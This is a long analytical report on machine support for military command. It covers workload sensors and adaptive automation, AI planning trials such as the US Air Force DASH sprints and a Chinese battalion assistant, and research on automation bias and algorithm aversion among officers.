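Sensors can pick up signs of workload, though most of these signs have more than one possible cause. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), a study of people supervising a simulated drone, divides workload into components and estimates each from several signals. For mental work it uses heart rate, variation in the time between heartbeats, pupil size, blinks and background noise. For visual work it adds where the eyes rest and how they move. For physical effort it uses heart rate, breathing and motion sensors.

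Heart rate is in two of those lists because an officer's pulse can rise when she runs to a truck or when three urgent messages arrive. Motion sensors help to distinguish the two causes. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also in the dark, so software also needs a measurement of the surrounding light.

Fatigue needs a different response from overload. An overloaded officer has too much to do at the moment, and taking a task away may help. An exhausted officer may struggle with an ordinary amount of work, and if the machine takes over most of it, her attention may drift further. She probably needs a relief officer and some sleep rather than a change to the display.

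In *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, de Greef and Arciszewski give two reasons not to rely on body signals alone. The body reacts after the work has increased, so the measurement comes late. People can also handle a hard task by working harder, and the sensors then detect strain while performance is still good.

De Greef and Arciszewski instead combine a person's performance with the demands of the task. On a warship, the software can count the aircraft and vessels the crew is tracking and note how complicated they are. It can also respond to a critical event, such as an unidentified aircraft coming within a set distance of the ship. A battalion's planning software could likewise count the route changes waiting for an answer. Body sensors are worth using only if they add information that the count doesn't provide.

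### The adaptation loop

Dylan Schmorrow, a US Navy officer, described early versions of such systems in an interview with Avionics Magazine (2005). A computer could hold back less important messages while a soldier was concentrating, or speak a warning to a driver whose eyes were busy.

Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built a complete loop that used EEG to measure the mental workload of twelve student air traffic controllers in France and trigger automation in response.

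| Step | What the system did |
|---|---|
| Measure | Recorded EEG through electrodes on the scalp, 256 times a second |
| Classify | Removed the effects of blinks, discarded stretches spoiled by other interference, and calculated a workload score from two brain rhythms |
| Compare | Averaged the score over 30 seconds and compared it with the student's own threshold |
| Act | Above the threshold, showed only critical alarms, hid irrelevant aircraft and made important ones easier to find |
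| Return | Below the threshold, restored the normal screen |

One of the rhythms, theta, tends to strengthen at the front of the head as a task gets harder. The other, alpha, tends to weaken further back. The software measured the strength *f* of each relevant signal and combined them:

score = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + … + b

To find the weights *w* and the constant *b*, Aricò and colleagues had each student do three minutes of easy work and three of hard work. The resulting classifier told the two apart with 75 per cent accuracy on average, give or take 10 points between students.

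Averaging prevents a single odd reading from changing the screen, but it adds delay. If a student's score jumps from 0.3 to 0.7 and the threshold is 0.5, the 30-second average takes 15 seconds to cross it. That delay is probably acceptable for a controller but may be too long for an officer under drone attack.

### Why the task needs two thresholds

The air traffic system used the same threshold to switch its help on and off. When a score hovers near that threshold, the help can switch on and off repeatedly, which can be especially disruptive if the machine is taking over a whole task.

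Suppose software takes over route monitoring when an officer's workload score rises above 0.70. Her successive scores are 0.66, 0.71, 0.68, 0.72, 0.69, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.48. If the software returns the task whenever the score falls below 0.70, the task changes hands six times. If it returns the task only when the score falls below 0.50, the task changes hands twice.

Taking the task away also lowers the score, which adds to the problem of random variation. If it lowers the score by 0.15, an officer at 0.75 drops to 0.60 as soon as the machine takes over. With a return threshold of 0.65, she would get the task straight back, her score would rise to 0.75, and she would lose the task again. The gap between the two thresholds therefore has to be wider than the drop in score caused by the takeover.

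A wide gap also leaves the task with the machine for longer, and the officer can lose track of it. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found that people with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer than people with less to resolve conflicts the automation had missed. A sensible system would show the officer what had changed and wait for her to accept the task, unless the machine could no longer continue.

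A low first threshold triggers help more often. *Evaluation of a Decision Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support* (2022) warns that designers who set the threshold arbitrarily risk making the system less effective.

### Does adaptation help?

An experiment that compares adaptive help with no help cannot show that the sensors were useful, because the same help given at random moments might have worked just as well. In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) designed a NASA study to separate the effect of the help from the effect of its timing. They divided 36 people into three groups, who tracked a moving target on a screen as the task switched between manual and automatic control.

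In one group, each person's own EEG controlled the switching. Each person in a second group received the same sequence of switches as someone in the first group, so the timing did not depend on their own brain activity. A third group received a random sequence. The first group made smaller tracking errors than either of the other groups and reported a lower workload. This is good evidence that using a person's own EEG to time help can be useful, at least in a simple laboratory task.

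The air traffic experiment was much more realistic, but it did not isolate the effect of timing because it never tested leaving the clearer display on throughout, which might have worked as well. Each student handled one 15-minute scenario with adaptation and one without. Adaptation improved a combined measure of reaction time (p = 0.045) and lowered the EEG workload score during hard work (p = 0.04). The students' own workload ratings did not differ significantly (p = 0.068). The benefit is plausible but uncertain, because the experiment had only twelve participants and made several comparisons, and the results were close to the usual cut-off of 0.05.

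Neither study measured the quality of a command decision. A clear brain signal also doesn't guarantee a difference in performance. *Measuring aviator workload using EEG* adjusted the difficulty of simulated flights to each aviator and found clear differences in EEG and reported workload, but no significant difference in performance. The EEG may have picked up strain before it affected performance, or strain the aviators could handle. A system that takes tasks away from aviators should act only in the first case, because in the second it would be a nuisance.

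The aviators in the study by Vogl and colleagues also tried two ways of handing over a task, in which the software either took it without asking or let them decide. Voluntary handovers helped aviators keep their understanding of the situation (p < 0.001) and rely on the automation more appropriately. The study therefore supports asking the pilot first. It doesn't show that body sensors can be used to time the offers, because the controller timed them with a model of workload and the heart and eye sensors only measured the results.

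If an officer is too busy to hand work over, the software could offer to take it and let her accept with a single press. It could take over automatically only in the few emergencies she has agreed to in advance.

### Most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it reports overload. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of overloaded moments (its sensitivity) and raises no alarm in 80 per cent of the others (its specificity). It checks an officer 1,000 times, and she is overloaded 10 per cent of the time.

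| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not overloaded | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms (about 31 per cent) are correct. False alarms outnumber true ones because the officer spends much more time coping than being overloaded.

Laboratory tests can hide this problem. The French students' calibration was half easy work and half hard. If overload is present half the time, 80 per cent of the same detector's alarms are correct. In a headquarters where most of the night is quiet, more than two-thirds of its alarms would be false, even if its sensitivity and specificity were unchanged.

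Raising specificity to 95 per cent would cut the false alarms from 180 to 45, and 64 per cent of alarms would then be correct. Requiring two detectors with the original accuracy to agree would have nearly the same effect if their errors were independent, but together they would catch only 64 of the 100 overloaded moments. If both detectors use heart rate, their errors are unlikely to be independent when the officer has just climbed a hill, because the exertion could trigger both.

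The other remedy is to limit what an alarm can do. In a drone-route simulator, Afergan (2014) changed the display only when the system's confidence was high, and only in parts the user had no reason to monitor. For the supply officer, a 31 per cent chance of overload may justify delaying a routine stores report by two minutes, but it would not justify giving the software her veto over detours.

### Brain-computer interfaces without surgery

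A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into an output that a machine can use. The French system was passive, since the students didn't try to control it. With an active interface, a person might imagine moving an arm to send a command.

DARPA's N3 programme, which began in 2018, aimed to develop interfaces for able-bodied soldiers that could both read signals from the brain and send signals to it, without surgery. Avoiding surgery matters because many soldiers would refuse an operation for the sake of a faster display.

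The 2025 and 2026 studies closest to command work are more modest. Hao and colleagues propose a way to direct an unmanned vehicle, and Qu and colleagues evaluate a drone display. Calibrated EEG can often distinguish easy work from hard work and can help to separate a few imagined movements. None of these studies recovered a plan from brain signals, or a commander's reasons for preferring one. An officer can communicate a decision, such as which road the tankers should take, more reliably by speaking.

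Movement is another obstacle outside the laboratory. The French system used wet electrodes and threw away recordings with sudden jumps, which talking and moving can cause. Such a system could lose much of an officer's signal when she is busiest, for example while she is shouting into a radio in the back of a truck.

### Emissions and personal data

Worn equipment has to transmit to share data, and an enemy with the right receiver can use a transmission to find its source. IVAS used a short-range wireless link between the weapon sight and the headset, and a radio to pass data around the company. DOT&E assessed how the system coped with cyber and electromagnetic threats in 2022, but the findings are in a classified annex, so the published results don't show how easily an enemy could have found or jammed it.

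Body sensors need not add much radio traffic. An EEG with nine electrodes, each read 256 times a second, produces 2,304 readings a second. A computer worn by the officer can process these readings and send the planning software a short message, such as "hold routine reports", only when her state changes.

Local processing also limits who can see the data. A commander has good reason to know that his supply officer is too tired to lead a column, but much less reason to see her heart trace, which might reveal a medical condition. A promotion board could mistake a high workload score for weakness, though the score might only show that she had the hardest job that night. An enemy who obtained the scores could time an attack for when the staff was exhausted.

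The students in France were volunteers who could refuse, and they appear in the published results only as a group. An officer whose commander orders her to wear a sensor has none of those protections unless the army writes them into its rules. If she thinks the data could lose her a command, she may leave the sensor off or wear it loosely, which will make the data less reliable for everyone who uses it.

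One workable rule is to delete the raw signals within minutes, show the officer her own score and tell the commander only whether she is fit for duty. But after a fatal mistake, investigators would need the signals to check whether the machine took over because she was overloaded or because it misread her. An army could keep an encrypted copy for a few days and release it only to an accident inquiry, but it would have to decide beforehand whether a disciplinary board could ask for it too.

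## Do officers decide better and faster with machine support?

Trials of planning software resemble command decisions more closely than the studies of brain signals do. The US Air Force ran three of the best-documented trials in Las Vegas in 2025, under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The trials focused on air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. In each two-week sprint, several companies and a military coding team built prototype software for one part of the battle manager's job. The Air Force then compared the results with those of battle managers working unaided.

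### The three DASH sprints

| Sprint (2025) | Task | People alone | With software, or software alone | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Work out which actions are possible, permitted and desirable, from strikes to rescue and resupply | No time given | Team's decision time cut seven-fold | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2, summer | Match weapons and aircraft to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on a par with people; one tool 70% valid |
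| DASH 3, September | Build a whole course of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable |

The first sprint is the most informative about officers who use the software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers ran a combat scenario with their usual tools, then similar but not identical scenarios with the prototypes, where they decided in a seventh of the time on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, but those two figures describe the software, not the team.

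Everyone worked unaided first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the teams start with the software. The battle managers had also helped the developers refine the tools during the sprint, so they knew the tools better than most users would. Henley writes for an Air Force public affairs office and doesn't give the number of participants or the raw times.

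In the second sprint, the software chose weapons for targets. This takes time because one strike may need two aircraft with different weapons, a third to gather intelligence and a data link between them. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review one tool's solutions to a single problem.

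Officials gave several figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the sprints, gave the times in the table. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used them to calculate that the software was 400 times as fast per plan. The whole set of plans arrived 120 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team, said recommendations were "16-fold faster" (Collins, *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, 2026). His lower figure may include the time people spent using the tools.

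Some of the fast plans were unusable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a plan that assigned a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target under cloud. A reviewer could easily miss this fault because the weapon might suit the target on a clear day. Claude blamed the two-week development period, which left no time to build in checks, and said a human would have to review the plans for the foreseeable future.

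The official claim that the software was as accurate as people doesn't contradict him, because people make mistakes too. But the Air Force did not say how many plans failed. It projected, but had not shown in a test, that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

### Behind the 97 per cent

The third sprint produced the most quoted result. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that AI systems built courses of action in under a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met the same standard. Ohlund's summary, "up to 90% faster", would put the AI time at nearly two minutes, so the official figures do not quite agree.

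The 97 per cent figure is for only one of the seven tools, while the human figure is for the participants in general, so the comparison is between the best tool and the average person. The account also omits the number of plans. If the tool produced 30 plans and 29 passed, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to 99 per cent.

People and software started from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. But before the test, the winning company had put all its data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. Ohlund described this work in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). A headquarters at war receives reports in a dozen formats, some with errors,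 and somebody would have to repeat this work every hour. Clean tables might also have helped the human planners, who did not get any.

The Air Force also deliberately made the test hard for people. Most participants had trained for air operations, but the problems included a strange electromagnetic signal and a disabled naval vessel that was adrift. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants worked under time pressure with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data, and often forgot or misremembered what they had read. The 48 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to how an experienced staff plans a familiar operation, but it may better reflect how people cope with a surprise at short notice, one of the situations where a commander would most want help.

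Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output. But the cloud problem from the second sprint was an omission, and the third sprint provided little evidence of whether developers had fixed it. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff had to announce effects such as closed airfields and delays themselves.

Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the team's model for reaching an executable plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

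### Viable plans and good outcomes

According to War on the Rocks, "viable and tactically valid" in these ratings essentially means that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. For the battalion's supply column, the valley road is viable if the trucks have enough fuel, the surface can bear their weight and they can arrive before dawn. The enemy may still have mined it. The main road and the forest track may also both be viable, yet far more people could die on one than on the other.

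To measure outcomes, experimenters have to carry out the plans against an opponent, at least in simulation. The StarCraft II test of COA-GPT did this and showed heavy friendly losses that checking only whether the plans were viable would have missed.

The average share of viable plans can also exaggerate the difference between staffs, because a commander carries out only one plan. Suppose a human staff offers three plans, each with a 48 per cent chance of being viable. If the plans' faults are independent, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 per cent. A commander who can recognise a viable plan therefore has an 86 per cent chance of carrying one out, which is much closer to the best tool's 97 per cent than the average of 48 is. If he can't tell the plans apart and picks at random, his chance is still 48 per cent.

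### What speed figures leave out

Plan-making is only part of the decision cycle, so a large gain in that step can mean a modest gain overall. Suppose the battalion's staff needs 60 minutes to get from the first report to a complete set of orders:

| Step | Staff alone | Machine drafts, no checking | Machine drafts, staff checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reports | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Judge the situation | 10 | 10 | 10 |
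| Work out courses of action | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Check the machine's plans | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Compare and choose | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Write and send orders | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total (minutes)** | **60** | **42** | **52** |

The software makes plans 19 times as fast but shortens the whole cycle by only 30 per cent. If the staff spends ten minutes checking, the saving falls to 13 per cent. If the software offers ten plans and the staff spends two minutes checking each, the checking takes 20 minutes and the whole cycle takes 62 minutes, longer than without the software. Staff officers who build a plan themselves check much of it as they go, so this extra time is needed only when a machine builds the plan.

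Even instant planning would leave 41 minutes of other work, so cutting the planner's time from one minute to one second hardly matters here. The trucks then need three and a half hours on the valley road. The 18 minutes saved are less than 7 per cent of the total time from the first report to the delivery of the fuel.

Speed matters more when the situation keeps changing. If a landslide closes the valley at midnight, the staff can have new options in a minute, while the column is still near the junction. The staff could also keep the 60-minute cycle and spend the 18 minutes telephoning someone about the bridge. The decision would be better but no faster, so a trial that measured only speed would show no benefit.

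Wording also affects how large a gain sounds. A cycle that falls from 60 minutes to 42 can be described as 30 per cent shorter or 43 per cent faster.

### The Chinese battalion assistant

In April 2026, news outlets coincidentally also gave a figure of 43 per cent for a battalion assistant from China's National University of Defense Technology. CW Pakistan attributes the figure to a paper by Bo Huang and colleagues, published on 12 March 2026 in *Command Control and Simulation*. The *South China Morning Post* reported on the system, and outlets in other countries retold the story.

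The assistant combines language models with live data and looks for critical information requirements, the unknowns on which a mission depends. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian report, describes a simulated landing in which armoured units were pushing inland. The assistant detected that the enemy was moving but that its reserves had not been seen, so it recommended reconnaissance, which could uncover an ambush. The researchers tested the system against five military experts who had served for an average of 12 years and had done research on amphibious warfare.

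The secondhand accounts differ on what the researchers measured. They include *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, from the Turkish site DonanımHaber, and The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*.

| Account | The 43 per cent | The figure above 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| CW Pakistan | The command team acted faster than before | Recall of vital data under jamming |
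| Digi24 | First the AI against experienced commanders, later the command team against its earlier pace | Recall of vital data under jamming |
| DonanımHaber | The decision cycle became shorter | Recall of critical data under jamming |
| The Defense Post | The AI decided faster than experienced commanders | Accuracy in identifying relevant information |

Most plausibly, a command team completed its decision cycle faster with the assistant than without it. Two of the accounts describe that comparison in detail, and it suits a system designed to support a commander. It fits less well with a contest against five experts, whose exact role is unclear. The retellings probably all go back to the same newspaper story, so their agreement adds little evidence. They also differ on whether the cycle was "43 per cent faster" or "43 per cent shorter", which would reduce a 60-minute cycle to about 42 or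 34 minutes respectively.

The other figure may have lost its technical meaning in the reporting. In computing, recall is the share of relevant items that a system finds, but a journalist could easily take the word to mean memory. That would explain why some accounts refer to recalling vital data and another to identifying relevant information. Suppose 20 of 500 reports matter and the assistant finds 18 of them. Its recall is 90 per cent whether it flags only those 18 or flags 200 irrelevant reports as well. An officer would also need to know its precision, the share of flagged reports that matter.

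Neither figure measures whether the team made better decisions, and five experts are too few to support a general claim about human commanders. According to DonanımHaber, the researchers acknowledged that they had trained the assistant for coastal operations and had not tested it thoroughly for cities or mountains. They also acknowledged a "cold start" problem, because the assistant has no baseline for a commander who is new or has no record of past decisions. It might therefore give the least help to inexperienced commanders, the kind described in the PLA's complaint about the "five incapables".

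The evidence establishes at most a simulated trial of a prototype, not a deployment. 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* reproduces the newspaper's headline, but its text says only that the military has "reportedly deployed" the system. CW Pakistan reports that developers embedded the assistant in a command information platform capable of supporting a battalion. That could have been done in a laboratory, and no account names a unit that uses the software. National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* judges that outsiders lack reliable information to establish how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, and describes AI-enabled command as a distant prospect. According to Pekingnology, the newspaper also misrepresented an earlier paper from the journal.

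### Wargames and field exercises

Teams can later lose the time they save in planning. The US Army War College team played for about half an hour before it noticed the flaw in Donovan's plan. Wilcox and Metcalf attribute the delay partly to anchoring, in which a first proposal shapes all later thinking. Because of earlier experiments, the organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset, but the players turned to Donovan as soon as the rules allowed it.

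In those earlier experiments, with staff officers of US Army Northern Command, language models were unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and retaining information over long exchanges. Newer models are better at much of this, so the results do not establish what current models can do. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think about a problem before using a machine to work on it, and stop using the machine if they no longer understand the plan. Nobody has tested in this setting whether either practice prevents anchoring.

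At the US Army's Command and General Staff College, 61 students played the staff of a division for two weeks while an AI system helped to play the corps above them. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes how one medical service officer with little targeting experience used the system to run the corps headquarters. When the organisers made a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, the system generated a request for intelligence on the gap that might open between the two divisions, as a human corps staff might well have done.

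Intelligence summaries and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, now averaged 20. This shows that more was written, but the exercise did not measure the quality of the students' decisions, and a staff that has to read 17 extra pages may decide more slowly. The article also warns of long but shallow products. By the third day, the system was projecting enemy movements five days ahead. But it had been generating much of the enemy's situation itself, and the organisers had fed its earlier summaries back into it. Its projections were therefore closer to a continuation of the scenario it had helped write than to a forecast of what an independent enemy would do.

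Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* reports more favourable findings from the same college, where AI-assisted wargaming was faster and explored more options. It also quotes a claim that the DASH sprints cut evaluation from several hours to a few minutes. That claim seems to overstate the benefit, because the Air Force's own figures for unaided planning were 16 and 19 minutes.

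The US Army is trying out AI with working formations through Next Generation Command and Control, its programme to bring commercial software and data into field headquarters. In the Ivy Sting exercises at Fort Carson, the 4th Infantry Division trained AI models to review sensor data, recognise possible targets and nominate them. The commander reviews each nomination and decides whether to order a fire mission. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes the aim as human decisions at machine speed but gives no times or error rates. The exercises run the software across dispersed command posts, with the limited data and computing power of units in the field. To learn whether commanders decide better, the Army would also have to record how many false nominations they reject and how many real targets the software misses.

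### The officer with the machine

The headline result of the third DASH sprint compares a machine alone with people alone. An army that intends to keep officers in charge needs to know instead whether officers perform better with the machine than without it. It also needs to know whether officers with the machine perform better than the machine alone, because an officer can make the machine's plan worse as well as better.

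*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to fall short of that standard when the task was to make a decision, and did better when it was to create something. They exceeded it when people alone were better than the AI, and fell short when the AI was better.

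Those experiments mostly used systems far weaker than today's, but newer work with language models has found a similar gap. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a group without them. The gap should be smaller in a headquarters, because officers know their trade better than patients know medicine, but a high score for the software alone does not mean that its users will do as well.

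A simple model shows why the value of a human check depends on the quality of the tool. Suppose an officer rejects 10 per cent of a machine's viable plans and half of its unviable ones. He replaces each rejected plan with one of his own, which is viable 48 per cent of the time.

| Viable plans from the machine alone | Viable plans after the officer's check |
|---|---|
| 70% | 74% |
| 97% | 93% |

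The officer's check improves results with the weaker tool but worsens them with the stronger one. It stops helping once about 82 per cent of the machine's plans are viable. That threshold would be higher if the officer made better plans of his own or rejected fewer of the machine's good ones.

This calculation counts every unviable plan as equally bad. If one of the 3 per cent would send a column over a failing bridge, catching it may be worth losing several good plans. The tool also reached 97 per cent with data that a company had prepared by hand. If it managed only 70 per cent with the raw reports from a real night, the officer's check would improve the result again.

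## Why do officers accept wrong advice and reject right advice?

How well an officer reviews a machine's recommendations depends on the share of wrong ones she catches and the share of right ones she rejects. Psychologists have studied both since the 1990s, mostly with pilots, students and members of the public. Armed forces can also learn from two disasters in which crews using similar air-defence systems made opposite mistakes.

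### Three mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An officer makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, for example by sending the tankers down the forest track because the planner recommends it, although she has a report that the ground is too soft. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the machine did not flag it, for example by not opening the engineers' message about the bridge because the planner raised no alarm. The opposite mistake is disuse, or algorithm aversion, in which she rejects right advice and follows her own worse judgement.

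The same officer can accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Suppose software recommends 1,000 route changes during a campaign, and 50 of them are wrong. The supply officer who reviews them rejects 15 of the wrong changes and accepts the other 35. She also rejects 19 of the 950 right ones.

| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 931 | 19 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations | 35 | 15 | 50 |
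| Total | 966 | 34 | 1,000 |

More than half of her rejections are mistakes. Ignoring the time it takes her, her review is still worthwhile if accepting a bad change does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is almost certainly true if the bad change leads to a mined road, but it may not be true if the change adds four minutes to the trip.

She would find it hard to notice these mistakes. She approves 96.6 per cent of the recommendations, close to the 95 per cent that a perfect reviewer would approve. The 35 bad recommendations looked good to her when she accepted them. Nobody drives the 19 routes she turned down, so she doesn't find out that they were better.

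### Why people stop checking

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had a very reliable but not perfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, these students responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with no computer. They also followed some of the computer's wrong recommendations, even though other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them.

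People doing several jobs take their attention off any that a machine seems to be handling. Usually this is sensible, because software saves no work if the officer rereads every report herself. But she cannot know in advance which reports the software has misread. Training doesn't remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues found in 1998 that professional airline pilots made the same kind of error in a simulator, and that some later remembered confirming signals that had never appeared.

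Long runs of correct advice make checking seem pointless. If 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong, an officer has an 82 per cent chance of seeing 20 good ones in a row. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A more accurate machine can still be worth having. Suppose an upgrade cuts the planner's wrong recommendations from 50 to 20, but the officer relaxes so much that she catches only 10 per cent of them, down from 30 per cent. Eighteen now get through instead of 35, though her review stops only two.

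Long runs of meaningless warnings can have the same effect. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often halted with an obscure error message and resumed when the operator pressed P, which some operators did dozens or hundreds of times a day. One of them restarted the machine several times during a real malfunction and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

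An officer can also read a recommendation carefully and still be unable to judge it because she has lost track of the situation. The American engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. An officer who has approved routes all night may know from the display where the trucks are. But if she doesn't know why the planner has been avoiding the valley for hours, she cannot foresee what rain will do to the remaining roads, and she has little to compare the next recommendation with.

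People can feel less responsible for a decision when more of them share it. The officer may assume that the programmers tested the planner, while the programmers assume that an officer will check its output. Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily help. In a later experiment, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss unflagged events and to follow wrong instructions.

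Rank probably matters too, though the evidence is thinner. A captain who rejects the planner's route may have to justify the delay to a colonel, but he rarely has to explain accepting it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that if senior officers write standing orders telling staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those officers are at fault, not a biased operator.

### Why people reject good advice

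People can quickly lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it fail. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not. This held even when they had seen the algorithm outperform a human.

Some loss of trust is reasonable. If the planner sends a tanker onto a weak bridge, it may have the wrong load ratings for every bridge in the district, and the officer should doubt all of those ratings. But she goes too far if she also stops trusting its fuel estimates, which come from different data.

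Confidence in one's own ability has a similar effect, and so may the fear of blame. People tend to judge a harmful action more severely than a harmful failure to act, even when the outcome is the same. An officer may therefore expect less criticism for rejecting a sound recommendation and keeping the trucks where they are than for sending them down a bad road. This incentive would be weaker in missile defence, where doing nothing can plainly kill people.

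### Civilians, cadets and senior officers

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on these errors in a military setting. The researchers recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received an opinion from an adviser, described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the opinion was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

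People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The estimated rate was 25 per cent for this group, 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

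A changed answer may be a correction, so these figures are not error rates. The upper end of the curve is also uncertain because few participants were near it. Only 25 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

Participants who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. People also changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds added time pressure, which is commonly thought to increase reliance, but also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure may not have been the cause.

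Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. For comparison they took 702 of the earlier participants who had been to university and were no older than 25. In rounds where people could see enough to check, their statistical model puts the chance of following wrong AI advice at 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a civilian. (The paper's other figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, appear to be lower because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.)

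The cadets had learned about AI and military decisions at West Point, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say they cannot prove that this caused the difference between cadets and civilians. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, which is close to guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend an answer. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, though perhaps not completely. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

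It is unclear whether the experiment measured a bias towards machines. Cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 per cent) as for an AI (6.5 per cent). The adviser's record mattered more. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Officers should trust a well-tested adviser more, but only if the test results are sound. In this experiment, the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other.

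The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 44 per cent of cadets' trials and 45 per cent of civilians'. It counts people as averse if they did not switch to the AI's answer when the AI was right. The trial counts suggest that many of these people had already identified the aircraft correctly and had nothing to change, so the true rate of disuse is probably much lower. The experiment did not test errors of omission.

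Evidence on senior officers comes from what they say about trust. In October 2023, Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI system in a fictional war and rated how much he or she trusted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was:

| Feature of the system | Higher trust | Lower trust |
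|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.70 (maximum) | 0.59 (moderate) |
| Control | 0.68 (shared with a human) | 0.59 (fully autonomous) |
| Purpose | 0.68 (collecting intelligence) | lower for strikes |

Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, when the system caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust, but whether an adversary also had the technology made no clear difference. The Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports a sample of nearly 100 officers and warns that they do not represent the US military.

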